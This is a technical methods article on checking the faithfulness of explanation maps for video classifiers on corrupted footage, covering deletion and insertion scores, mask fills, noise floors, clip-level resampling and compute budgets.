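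## Checking that an explanation still does its job on degraded footage

An explanation can stay the same on a degraded clip and still become wrong. In the earlier two-pixel example, a mask that keeps only the stream pixel is sufficient on the clean frame. On the dark frame, the same mask preserves only 0.4 of the 0.8 score, so it is perfectly stable but no longer sufficient. A tester therefore has to check the explanation of the degraded clip against the model's output on that clip, using a test that fits the method's target quantity.

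Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* proposes a score meant to catch explanation maps that don't change when the prediction does. The software hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how much each mask changes the prediction and the map. Regions that strongly affect the prediction should also strongly affect the map, so the score is the rank correlation between the two effects. The score doesn't test whether the map highlights the right regions, because a wrong map can also change along with the prediction.

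### Matching the test to the explanation

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common faithfulness tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how little the model's score falls when only the highlighted part of the input remains. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when that part is removed. Infidelity measures how badly the importance numbers predict the effect of changes to the input.

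On the clean two-pixel frame, the stream pixel alone passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the jug pixel keeps the score at 1 after the stream pixel is removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test needs to be justified by the setting and by what the explanation is supposed to tell people about the model. The sufficiency test suits a sufficiency mask, since the method is meant only to find a region that is enough on its own.

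To test such a mask on a corrupted clip, the tester keeps the region, fills the rest as the method does, and measures the change in the output. Trędowicz and colleagues also remove up to 90% of the picture's pixels, from least to most important, and record the class probability as they do so. A higher average probability means that the pixels ranked most important are enough to keep the probability high as more of the others are removed. They repeat the test with a second fill, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise.

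A sufficient region may still be larger than necessary. In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) show two masks that score nearly the same on standard tests, although one highlights much that the model doesn't need. Their score compares accuracy on the highlighted part with accuracy on the rest, and subtracts the share of the picture that the mask covers. It depends on a cutoff for what counts as highlighted, which they choose to maximise the score. A corruption test should use a fixed cutoff chosen on clean clips, because choosing a new one at each severity could hide a decline.

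Integrated Gradients has a more exact requirement, the sum rule in its definition, so the tester can measure how far the shares miss the required total:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\left|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\right|}{\left|f(x) - f(x')\right|}$$

Suppose the raw score for "pouring water" is 1 for the reference, 9 for the clean clip and 3 for the dark clip. The shares should add up to 8 on the clean clip and 2 on the dark one. If they add up to 1.9 on the dark clip, the error is 5%, and the tester should add more steps to the integral.

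A map can pass this check and still divide the total wrongly. On the dark two-pixel frame, the shares (0.8, 0) have the right total, but the correct shares are (0.4, 0.4). Yeh and colleagues add that a fixed reference doesn't account for noise in the input, and propose random references scattered around a fixed one. On grainy footage, some of the total may come from the grain, and we can't tell how much from the sum rule.

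Infidelity would be the wrong test for this method. On the clean two-pixel frame, the correct Integrated Gradients shares are (0.5, 0.5). These imply that the score should fall by 0.5 when one pixel goes black, but it doesn't fall at all.

For LIME, the tester should measure how well its simple model $g$ predicts the classifier's scores on new masked copies of the clip:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_z \big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2}{\sum_z \big(f(z) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

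The plain error is misleading on degraded footage because the classifier's scores often vary less there. For example, if the scores of the masked copies have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the clean clip and LIME's typical error is 0.10, $R^2$ is 0.84. If the standard deviation is 0.05 on the compressed clip and the typical error is 0.04, $R^2$ falls to 0.36 even though the error has more than halved.

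Applying the explanation fitted to the clean clip to degraded footage is a separate test. The closest published experiment is in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), which built simple models to imitate a neural network and measured how much less accurately they did so after the data shifted. The paper's own method, ROPE, lost less than 10% of its accuracy at imitating the network when the correlations between inputs changed, while another method, MUSE, did badly after even small changes in the inputs' averages. The data were synthetic tables with 2 to 10 columns, so the figures don't carry over to video.

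If the user wants the map to locate an object, the tester can compare it with annotated regions. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses two scores. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's box. AUROC is the chance that a random pixel inside the annotated region ranks above a random pixel outside it. A map with the same value everywhere gets 0.5 on AUROC. On the pointing game, it gets the share of the picture that the box covers, and the paper leaves out pictures where the box covers more than half. In shaky footage, the box has to move with the object in every frame.

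### Deletion and insertion step by step

Deletion checks whether a map puts the pixels in the right order of importance:

1. Rank all pixels in the clip from most to least important.
2. Record the class probability for the full clip.
3. Replace the top 20% of pixels with the reference input and record the probability again.
4. Continue in steps of 20% until nothing of the clip remains.
5. Plot the probability against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

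A good map removes what the model needs first, so the probability falls quickly and the area is small. Insertion restores the pixels in the same order, so there a large area is better. These invented curves are for one kitchen clip before and after compression:

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, clean | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
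| Deletion, compressed | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Insertion, clean | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Insertion, compressed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

To get the area, the tester adds the six values, counting the first and last at half, and multiplies by the step size. For deletion on the clean clip, this is

$$0.2 \times (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.265$$

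For the compressed clip it is 0.210, which looks like an improvement. But the compressed curve started at 0.45, so there was less area to begin with. The tester can correct for this by rescaling each curve between its own end points. If $p_0$ is the probability for the full clip, $p_1$ the probability for the fully masked clip and $A$ the area, the normalised area is

$$\tilde A = \frac{A - p_1}{p_0 - p_1}$$

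| Test | Raw area, clean | Raw area, compressed | Normalised, clean | Normalised, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.265 | 0.210 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.721 | 0.312 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The raw areas disagree about whether the map got better or much worse. After normalising, both tests show a moderate decline.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) found a similar problem when comparing language models. AOPC is a score based on how far the prediction falls as a tester removes words. Its highest possible value was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be high for the first and low for the second. The lowest and highest possible scores also differed between inputs. Rescaling each score between these limits changed the ranking of the models considerably but mostly preserved the ranking of the explanation methods. Applying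 this result to video is an inference, based on the limits also differing between clean and corrupted clips. Raw areas are reasonably safe for comparing methods on the same clips at one severity, but not for comparing severities.

Researchers still use raw insertion and deletion areas on altered images. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that its method doubled the insertion area on a transformed version of COCO and cut the deletion area from 0.0300 to 0.0258. These are fair comparisons with another method on the same images, but a deletion area of 0.03 could mean either that the map ranked the evidence highly or that the model had little confidence in the class from the start.

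Normalised scores become unreliable when $p_0$ and $p_1$ are nearly equal. If the full clip scores 0.08 and the masked clip 0.05, random fluctuations of 0.01 shift the result by a third. The tester should set a minimum gap in advance and report how many clips fall below it. It also helps to score a random ranking on the same corrupted clip, since a fragile model's confidence may drop quickly whichever pixels are masked first.

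Steps of 20% are too coarse for small objects. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* plots deletion against the logarithm of the share of the image removed, because the evidence in its gigapixel images can take up less than 0.01% of the picture. A thin stream of water isn't that small, but the first 20% step could easily remove all of it.

Video can also be ranked by frame or by patch. *READ* (2026) runs the insertion and deletion tests three times, ranking whole frames, patches within each frame, and all patches in the clip together. A map could score well on patches but badly on frames if it highlighted the jug but not the moment of pouring. The paper combines the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

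### Masking footage that is already blurred

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) masks a region with a constant colour, random noise or blur. Blur is popular because it avoids hard edges, but it may remove very little from footage that is already blurred.

A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ reduces the contrast of stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels to a share

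$$c = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A blur with $\sigma = 10$, the width the 2017 paper used, leaves stripes 30 pixels apart with 11% of their contrast, so masking a clean clip removes 89%. If the footage is already blurred by the same amount, masking reduces the contrast from 11% to about 1% of the original, which is about a ninth of the reduction on a clean clip. The probability might then fall only from 0.45 to 0.38 even when the whole clip is masked. Every map would get a nearly flat deletion curve, and insertion would start close to its final value.

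This is inferred from how blur works, and none of the studies in this section tested blur masking on already blurred footage. Some of their results on clean images are consistent with it. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes that, of the references it tested, only blur uses the picture being explained. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) found that slight blurring adds almost no artefacts but also removes almost no information. It used $\sigma = 14$ partly because it required accuracy to drop to zero on completely blurred images.

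A fixed uniform colour avoids the problem for blurred footage, but black has the same problem on dark footage, so one fill won't suit every corruption. The tester should run at least two fills at every severity and report $p_1$ for each. If $p_1$ rises with severity, the fill is removing less.

### Scoring appearance and motion separately

Vasu and colleagues provide the most detailed faithfulness test for video explanations. Their method produces an appearance mask and a motion mask for each clip. The appearance mask gives a value to every pixel in every frame, and the software blurs whatever the mask leaves out. The motion mask gives one value to each frame, and the software replaces each discarded frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which stops the movement but keeps the picture sharp.

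The classifiers for the two cooking datasets have separate outputs for nouns and verbs. The software adjusts the appearance mask using the noun probability and the motion mask using the verb probability. An extra penalty discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in discarded frames, which never reach the model. SSv2 has no separate nouns and verbs, so the method uses the probability of the whole action and biases the motion mask towards frames with a lot of optical flow.

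In a cooking clip that the model labelled "pour water", the motion mask kept two of the eight frames, both showing a hand operating the tap above a pot. It discarded frames in which the camera showed the whole sink or turned away. The appearance mask covered the tap, the pot and the hand.

Vasu and colleagues also score appearance and motion separately. For appearance, they blur or restore pixels in order and track the noun probability. For motion, they freeze or unfreeze frames in order and track the verb probability. They tested on 400 clips from EGTEA Gaze+ (first-person cooking video), 9,385 from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 200 from SSv2. The table compares their method with STEP and Extremal Perturbation, to which they added a motion mask. The first number in each cell is for TSM, a convolutional network, and the second is for TimeSformer.

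| Dataset | Test | Factored masks | STEP | Extremal Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA | Appearance deletion | 0.27 / 0.20 | 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.41 / 0.24 |
| EGTEA | Motion deletion | 0.25 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| EGTEA | Appearance insertion | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| EGTEA | Motion insertion | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.71 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Appearance deletion | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.12 |
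| EPIC-Kitchens | Motion deletion | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.37 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Appearance insertion | 0.44 / 0.29 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.54 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | Motion insertion | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.39 |
| SSv2 | Appearance deletion | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| SSv2 | Motion deletion | 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| SSv2 | Appearance insertion | 0.31 / 0.37 | 0.36 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.42 |
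| SSv2 | Motion insertion | 0.25 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.47 |

The new method had the lowest deletion area in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except appearance on SSv2 with TSM. It usually trailed on insertion, which Vasu and colleagues attribute to its smaller masks. To test this, they made artificial masks with a fixed share of well-chosen pixels and enlarged them twelvefold. Insertion rose by 16–61%, while deletion changed by only 9–12%. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion tends to favour broader maps, and doesn't use it alone to rank methods.

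The paper's claim that its masks are about five times sparser is roughly right for the cooking videos in EPIC-Kitchens. With TSM, the appearance mask kept 10.3% of pixels on that dataset, compared with 50.4% for ordinary Extremal Perturbation and 66.1% for ordinary STEP. On SSv2 it kept 22.8%, which is 2.3 times sparser than Extremal Perturbation and 3.5 times sparser than STEP. But Extremal Perturbation searches for a region of fixed size, so its 50% largely reflects the size chosen in advance. A single combined mask, built with the new method's sparsity penalty, kept only about twice as many pixels as the appearance mask.

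Another test in the paper removes the region a mask selects and counts how often the predicted class changes. With TSM on EGTEA, the class changed in 82% of clips for the new motion mask and in at most 12% for the others. The paper concludes that its method also did best on this test for appearance, but in its table STEP did better on all three datasets. STEP's masks are much larger, so removing them destroys more of the picture.

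The two masks also don't separate appearance from motion cleanly. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues divided each mask's response to the wrong output by its response to the intended one, so a ratio of 0 would mean no leakage. The median was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, so in a typical clip the motion mask responded more strongly to the noun output than to the verb output. The separate objectives still helped a little, since merging them on 50 clips worsened the deletion score from 0.128 to 0.152 for appearance and from 0.234 to 0.285 for motion.

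One of the paper's sensitivity tests shows why deletion needs a second score beside it. With a very weak separation penalty on SSv2, the motion mask shrank to almost nothing and motion insertion was only 0.042, yet the deletion scores looked excellent, at 0.018 for appearance and 0.026 for motion. The main SSv2 result may have a milder form of this problem. The frames kept by the motion mask preserved TSM's predicted class in only 13% of clips, so some of the low deletion scores may come from curves that start low.

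The appendix has no corruption test. The closest test raises the resolution from 224 to 512 pixels, and the classifier's confidence in unmasked clips fell from 0.855 to 0.215. Vasu and colleagues say they can't meaningfully judge the explanations at 512 pixels because the classifiers had trained at 224. A badly corrupted clip would cause the same difficulty. With milder corruption, the two scores could show whether darkness mainly removes evidence about the jug or about the pouring.

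### Testing concepts and written reasons by intervention

A concept such as "flowing liquid" has no pixels to delete, so the tester has to change the concept itself and check whether the prediction changes. TraCE's final classifier is linear, so setting a concept's score to zero changes the class score by exactly the stated contribution, however degraded the footage is. The tester should therefore also repeat TraCE's test with reversed clips at every level of degradation. If the prediction no longer reverses, the concept may have stopped tracking the movement.

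To test a written reason such as "the glass fills from the jug", the tester can mask the jug and measure how much the probability of the model's answer drops, then repeat this with an unrelated area of the same size. If the two drops are equal, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it is fluent.

Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, apply the same idea to explanations of robot failures. Their robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If $r(c)$ is the chance of failure with a set of corruptions $c$, the effect of corruption $k$ is

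$$\Delta_k = r(c) - r(c \text{ without } k)$$

Measuring directly how much a corruption affects a robot's risk requires many runs with and without the corruption. Sobolewski and colleagues trained a model to estimate this effect from a single image. The model represents the scene and the corruptions separately, sets the part for one corruption to zero, and predicts the risk again. They tested it on a robot arm with the task "put the cube in the bowl", using 150 runs, 25 for each condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general vision-language model, rated each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10, and they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

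| Corruption | Measured effect | Trained model's estimate | Vision-language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The general model ranked the corruptions correctly but overestimated the effect of each, especially the harmless extra object. The fog result is weaker evidence of overestimation than it looks. If the robot never failed on clean images, 0.56 means 14 failures in 25 runs, and the 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.73 includes the model's estimate of 0.70. The evidence is clearer for the extra object, where the robot failed once in 25 runs and the interval's upper limit is about 0.20.

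The comparison also favours the trained model. It learned from failures of the same robot, and the measured effects are based partly on the runs it trained on. The general model got only one successful and one failed example per corruption, plus a clean pair, and it rated responsibility rather than the reduction in risk. Even so, its ratings show that a plausible account of what went wrong can be very wrong about how much each cause mattered.

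Simulated tests with 2,500 runs for each of two robot models showed that removing corruptions one at a time can mislead. For OpenVLA, a widely used robot model, correcting only the lighting reduced the risk of failure by an estimated 0.04, and correcting only the camera angle reduced it by an estimated 0.19, because either problem was enough to make the robot fail. Correcting both reduced the risk by an estimated 0.86, close to the measured 0.85.

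The estimate for fog also varied across six fog levels, five of which were absent from the training data. Sobolewski and colleagues compared these estimates with a constant value rather than with failures measured at each level, so they showed that the estimate changes with severity, but not that it changes by the right amount.

### The dispute over masked images

Deletion and insertion tests give the model pictures unlike any it trained on, so a drop in probability may come from the missing evidence or from the strangeness of the picture. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) masked random pixels but left most of each picture visible, and the classifiers still changed their answers. For other masked pictures, the new answers included "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

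The choice of fill can also change which method ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. They show why with a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Blacking out pixel $i$ changes the score by $w_i x_i$, so methods such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion rank first. Adding random noise changes the score by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not on the pixel's brightness, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad rank first instead.

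Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures very unlike the model's training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from pictures closer to it. Insertion may therefore reward whichever map makes the picture resemble the training data soonest. They also found that fills which remove more information produce stranger pictures, and that filling gaps with an image generator didn't solve this. They propose a fill optimised for each model so that the model's last hidden layer gives no response.

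In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), the right fill for deleted pixels depends on what the images show. The paper uses maps of defects on silicon wafers, where zero means background. Filling with zero therefore removes a defect, while blurring may leave enough of it for the classifier to use. Switching from zero to blur moved one network from the middle of the deletion ranking to the bottom.

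Cohen and colleagues instead use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the 10% to 50% of patches that the explanation map marks as most important, turning them into the class that the model ranked second. The map scores only if the model's prediction changes to that class. The score is higher when the evidence for the new class lies in the repainted area or where that class already had support.

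The tests are judged by how far apart they score real and random maps. Repainting separated the two better than blurring did on three convolutional networks (0.49 against 0.43, 0.55 against 0.42, and 0.69 against 0.20) but not on a transformer (0.57 against 0.59). In a study, 22 people overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first. This is evidence that the maps look sensible to people, but not that they reflect what the model used.

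The repainting test has its own biases. A method's score depends partly on the shape of its maps, because one large connected patch gives the generator room to draw a new object. This probably helps Grad-CAM and hurts methods with scattered maps, such as SmoothGrad. The test also works only for classes the generator can draw well enough, which for ResNet-50 was 661 of ImageNet's 1,000. On degraded footage, a repainted patch would be sharp and clean in a grainy frame. The tester could avoid this by repainting the clean clip and then applying the corruption, but the patch would still have to stay consistent from frame to frame.

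Retraining a model on masked pictures makes such pictures familiar to it. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the tester removes the most important pixels from every picture, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy should mean a better explanation method, but many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute this to pixels with strongly negative importance values. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive values first, so the negative ones stay in the picture. These often lie on the object, and the retrained model can recognise it from them.

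Cai and colleagues keep the most important pixels and count higher accuracy as better. Their fastest version adjusts only the model's final layer, using 10% of the training data and a tenth of the training time, making it about 100 times faster than full retraining. They also run the reverse test, removing pixels in order of absolute value, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and the plain gradient 2.8. On the transformer SwinT, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3, while a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.1.

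The researchers count it in their test's favour that Integrated Gradients performs best in the small experiments, as they expected from theory. But they also filled removed pixels with the method's own reference input, which may give it an advantage. They raise a similar objection to using image generators, because the tester can then no longer control the removal precisely.

Retraining also changes the model being tested, although freezing all but the last layer limits this. For degraded footage, the tester would need explanations for thousands of training clips at every severity. Training on those clips would make the model more robust to the corruption, so the result would no longer describe the model in the kitchen camera. Retraining also measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of one dark clip is right.

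Even when an explanation gets a good masking score, the model may reach the same answer on the masked picture through a different internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adjusts maps directly to maximise their insertion score, then compares the model's internal computation on the full and masked pictures. A tester with access to the network could make the same comparison on corrupted video, using one of the later layers and a few clips at each severity.

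## Sizing, running and reporting a test

Suppose a tester wants to know which of six explanation methods holds up best on footage from the kitchen camera. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the tester applies four corruptions (noise, motion blur, darkness and compression), each at five severities, to 200 clips. Including the clean original, each clip has 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 versions. That makes 4,200 versions in total and, with six methods, 25,200 explanations.

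A few methods take most of the computing time. The table is based on 50 model runs a second, with each gradient calculation counted as three runs.

| Method | Model runs per explanation | Time for 4,200 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 4 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients, 200 steps | 600 | 14 hours |
| Occlusion, 784 regions | 785 | 18 hours |
| LIME, 1,000 masked copies | 1,000 | 23 hours |
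| RISE, 4,000 masked copies | 4,000 | 93 hours |

RISE alone needs 16.8 million model runs and takes 93 of the 149 hours. Scoring every map by deletion and insertion in steps of 20% adds less than two hours. Measuring maximum sensitivity takes far longer because it requires recomputing the explanation for every altered copy of the input. Ten copies per clip version would add more than 900 hours for RISE.

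Published times are a poor guide to how long a test will take, because the number of samples, the model and the hardware all affect them. One LIME explanation of an image took 1.5 seconds in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), 4.4 seconds in *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) and 28.6 seconds in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025). SmoothGrad took 0.02 seconds per photograph in Nishankar and colleagues' test but 2.3 seconds per clip in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022). Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that building the masked copies takes appreciable time on top of the model runs. It's better to run ten clips through the whole procedure first and time them.

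Saving every map lets the tester try another score later without repeating the run. The 25,200 maps take about 81 GB if each has 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels at 32 bits per value.

### What to cut first

The safest way to save time is to use fewer steps in Integrated Gradients, because the tester can use the sum rule to check whether there are still enough. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) used 64 steps to explain a weather-forecasting model. The shares missed the required total by about 1% or less in most cases and by 3% in the worst. Going from 200 steps to 64 would cut the time from 14 hours to 4.5. The tester should check the error on corrupted clips as well as clean ones.

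The larger savings have to come from RISE, and each of them loses something:

| Cut | RISE time | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Severities 1, 3 and 5 only | 58 hours | The severity at which the maps start to change |
| Three corruptions | 71 hours | Everything about the fourth |
| 100 clips | 47 hours | Error margins grow by 40%, and rare failures may not appear |
| RISE on 50 clips, other methods on 200 | 23 hours | Error margins double for any comparison with RISE |
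| 1,000 masked copies | 23 hours | Every map gets noisier |

Dropping severities 2 and 4 is a sensible next step, because the tester can run severity 2 later if the maps at severities 1 and 3 are very different.

The last two cuts save the same time, but cutting clips is usually better than cutting masked copies. With fewer clips, the average similarity is less certain. With fewer masked copies, the average itself falls, because two noisy maps resemble each other less, and adding clips doesn't correct this. If random error is the only difference between two RISE maps of the same input, their correlation with $N$ masked copies each should be about

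$$r_N = \frac{1}{1 + k/N}$$

where $k$ depends on the model and the input. Koprolin and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.68 between independent runs with 1,024 masked copies. This implies $k \approx 480$ and predicts 0.06 for 32 copies, which is what they found. A video model with the same $k$ would reach 0.89 with 4,000 copies and 0.67 with 1,000.

Even tens of thousands of masked copies may not be enough for RISE to produce consistent maps. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, using 32,768 masked copies each time. By the paper's somewhat arbitrary threshold, the three maps agreed for only 389 photographs. If the model processes 50 copies a second, each map takes about 11 minutes.

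LIME needs fewer masked copies of an image when the regions are fewer and larger. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, repeated LIME on scanned documents with between 100 and 8,000 masked copies. Agreement between runs rose with the number of copies, and rose faster with fewer regions. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.975 with a 4 by 4 grid and 0.615 with a 30 by 10 grid combined with boxes around the text.

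However, a large region can hide a small object. When each piece of text had its own box, LIME ranked an identification code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC regions, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. Telnoff and colleagues say the SLIC regions merged the code with its surroundings. A thin stream of water could drop out of the ranking in the same way.

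### Measuring the noise floor

Explanation methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, RISE and sampled Shapley values, can give different results on repeated runs with the same input. A tester has to measure this variation, called the noise floor, on clean clips before attributing any change to corruption.

Lindl and colleagues measured it for LIME and two variants, LILI and LIME-G. LIME normally fills a hidden region with the region's average colour, while the variants fill it with plausible content from an image generator. The researchers ran each method ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the regions the same but making new masked copies for every run.

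The score was Kendall's $W$, which measures how well several rankings agree. If $m$ runs rank $n$ regions, $R_i$ is the sum of region $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums, then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Kendall's $W$ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0.1 for ten random rankings. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of runs.

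| Method | Average $W$ | Standard deviation across images | Average Spearman correlation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 | 12.4 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 | 9.0 |

The generated fills took two to three times as long and gave less repeatable rankings. One likely reason is that a generator fills a region differently depending on what else is hidden, whereas LIME's average colour is always the same.

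These figures probably make all three methods look more consistent than they are, because $W$ covered only the ten regions with the largest average weights. Telnoff and colleagues compared the rankings of all regions and got an average correlation of 0.432 with Quickshift, LIME's default way of drawing regions. They used images of documents, not photographs, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows why a tester shouldn't take a noise floor from another study.

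Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows how a noise floor can change a conclusion. The study explained a model's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced their exact ages with the midpoints of age ranges in six different ways. The importance assigned to age changed by more than the method's noise floor in all six cases with KernelSHAP, a sampled Shapley method, but in only two with LIME. Without the repeated runs, LIME's changes in the other four cases could have been mistaken for effects of the new age values.

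Patel notes that the runs with exact and grouped ages shared the same random draws, which cancelled some of the noise, while the noise floor came from runs with different draws. The floor may therefore have been too high and hidden small real changes. A corruption test can avoid this by using new draws for both the clean-against-clean and clean-against-corrupted comparisons.

Corruption can also make the maps noisier, so the tester should repeat some corrupted clips too. If two runs on the clean clip correlate at $r_c$, two runs on the corrupted clip correlate at $r_d$, and only noise separates the clean and corrupted maps, the expected correlation between them is $\sqrt{r_c\,r_d}$. For example, if $r_c$ is 0.80 and $r_d$ is 0.45, the expected correlation is 0.60, so a measured value of 0.60 is no evidence that the explanation changed. Running RISE five times on each of 20 clips, both clean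 and at severity 5 of one corruption, takes about four and a half hours.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing LIME's random seed, the number that determines its random draws, and warns that the software that marks out the regions can also be random. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the map less noisy, because a different seed would still give a different map. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's maps changed with both the seed and the number of masked copies, so a report should state both.

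### Resampling by clip

The 200 clips contain 3,200 frames, but these aren't 3,200 independent pieces of evidence. If a map misses the jug in frame 8, it will probably miss it in frame 9 too. If scores for frames of the same clip have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ frames in clips of $m$ frames are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With $\rho = 0.8$ and 16 frames per clip, the 3,200 frames are worth 246.

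The same problem arises with several altered copies of one input. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, averages the scores of all copies of an original input and then resamples the originals. For video, the procedure is:

1. For each clip, method, corruption and severity, average the scores over frames and repeated runs.
2. Draw 200 clips at random from the 200, allowing repeats.
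3. Calculate the difference between two methods on the drawn clips, using the same clips for both.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If several clips come from one recording, the tester should draw whole recordings instead.

Suppose method A has an average similarity of 0.64 and method B has 0.62, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.20 across clips. Resampling clips gives a 95% range for the difference of −0.008 to 0.048, which includes zero. Resampling frames as if they were independent gives a narrower range of about 0.012 to 0.028, which makes A's lead look more secure than it is. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) also reports how often a top-ranked choice stays near the top after resampling. In this example, A would beat B in about 92% of the clip resamples, so the test favours A but doesn't rule out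 that B is as good or better.

Published leads can be just as fragile. In Gaya-Morey and colleagues' pointing game on TPN, Video SOS beat the runner-up, Video LOCO, by 16 hits to 11. The strongest case for Video SOS is that it hit the same 11 clips and five more. In that case, if the methods were equally good, all five clips would still favor the same method by chance one time in 16. Even with 500 images, Aksoy found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients (p = 0.156).

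Six methods form 15 pairs, and testing each pair under 20 combinations of corruption and severity gives 300 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, about 15 of the 300 would look significant by chance even if the methods didn't differ. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of $n$ p-values to be below $0.05/n$, the next below $0.05/(n-1)$, and so on. It uses the word "comparable" for differences that don't meet these thresholds.

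Testing more clips doesn't show whether a ranking of explanation methods holds for other models. Nishankar and colleagues ranked eleven methods on eight networks, treating each network as one observation. The difference between two methods' average ranks was significant only if it exceeded 5.34 places.

### Curves and worst cases

An average over severities can hide the result that matters most to the user. In this invented example, both methods average 0.66:

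| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Method B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Method A suits a camera with slightly grainy footage, while method B suits one that often records in near-darkness. A plot of similarity against severity makes this difference easy to see. The plot should also show the noise floor, the 95% ranges and the retention at each severity.

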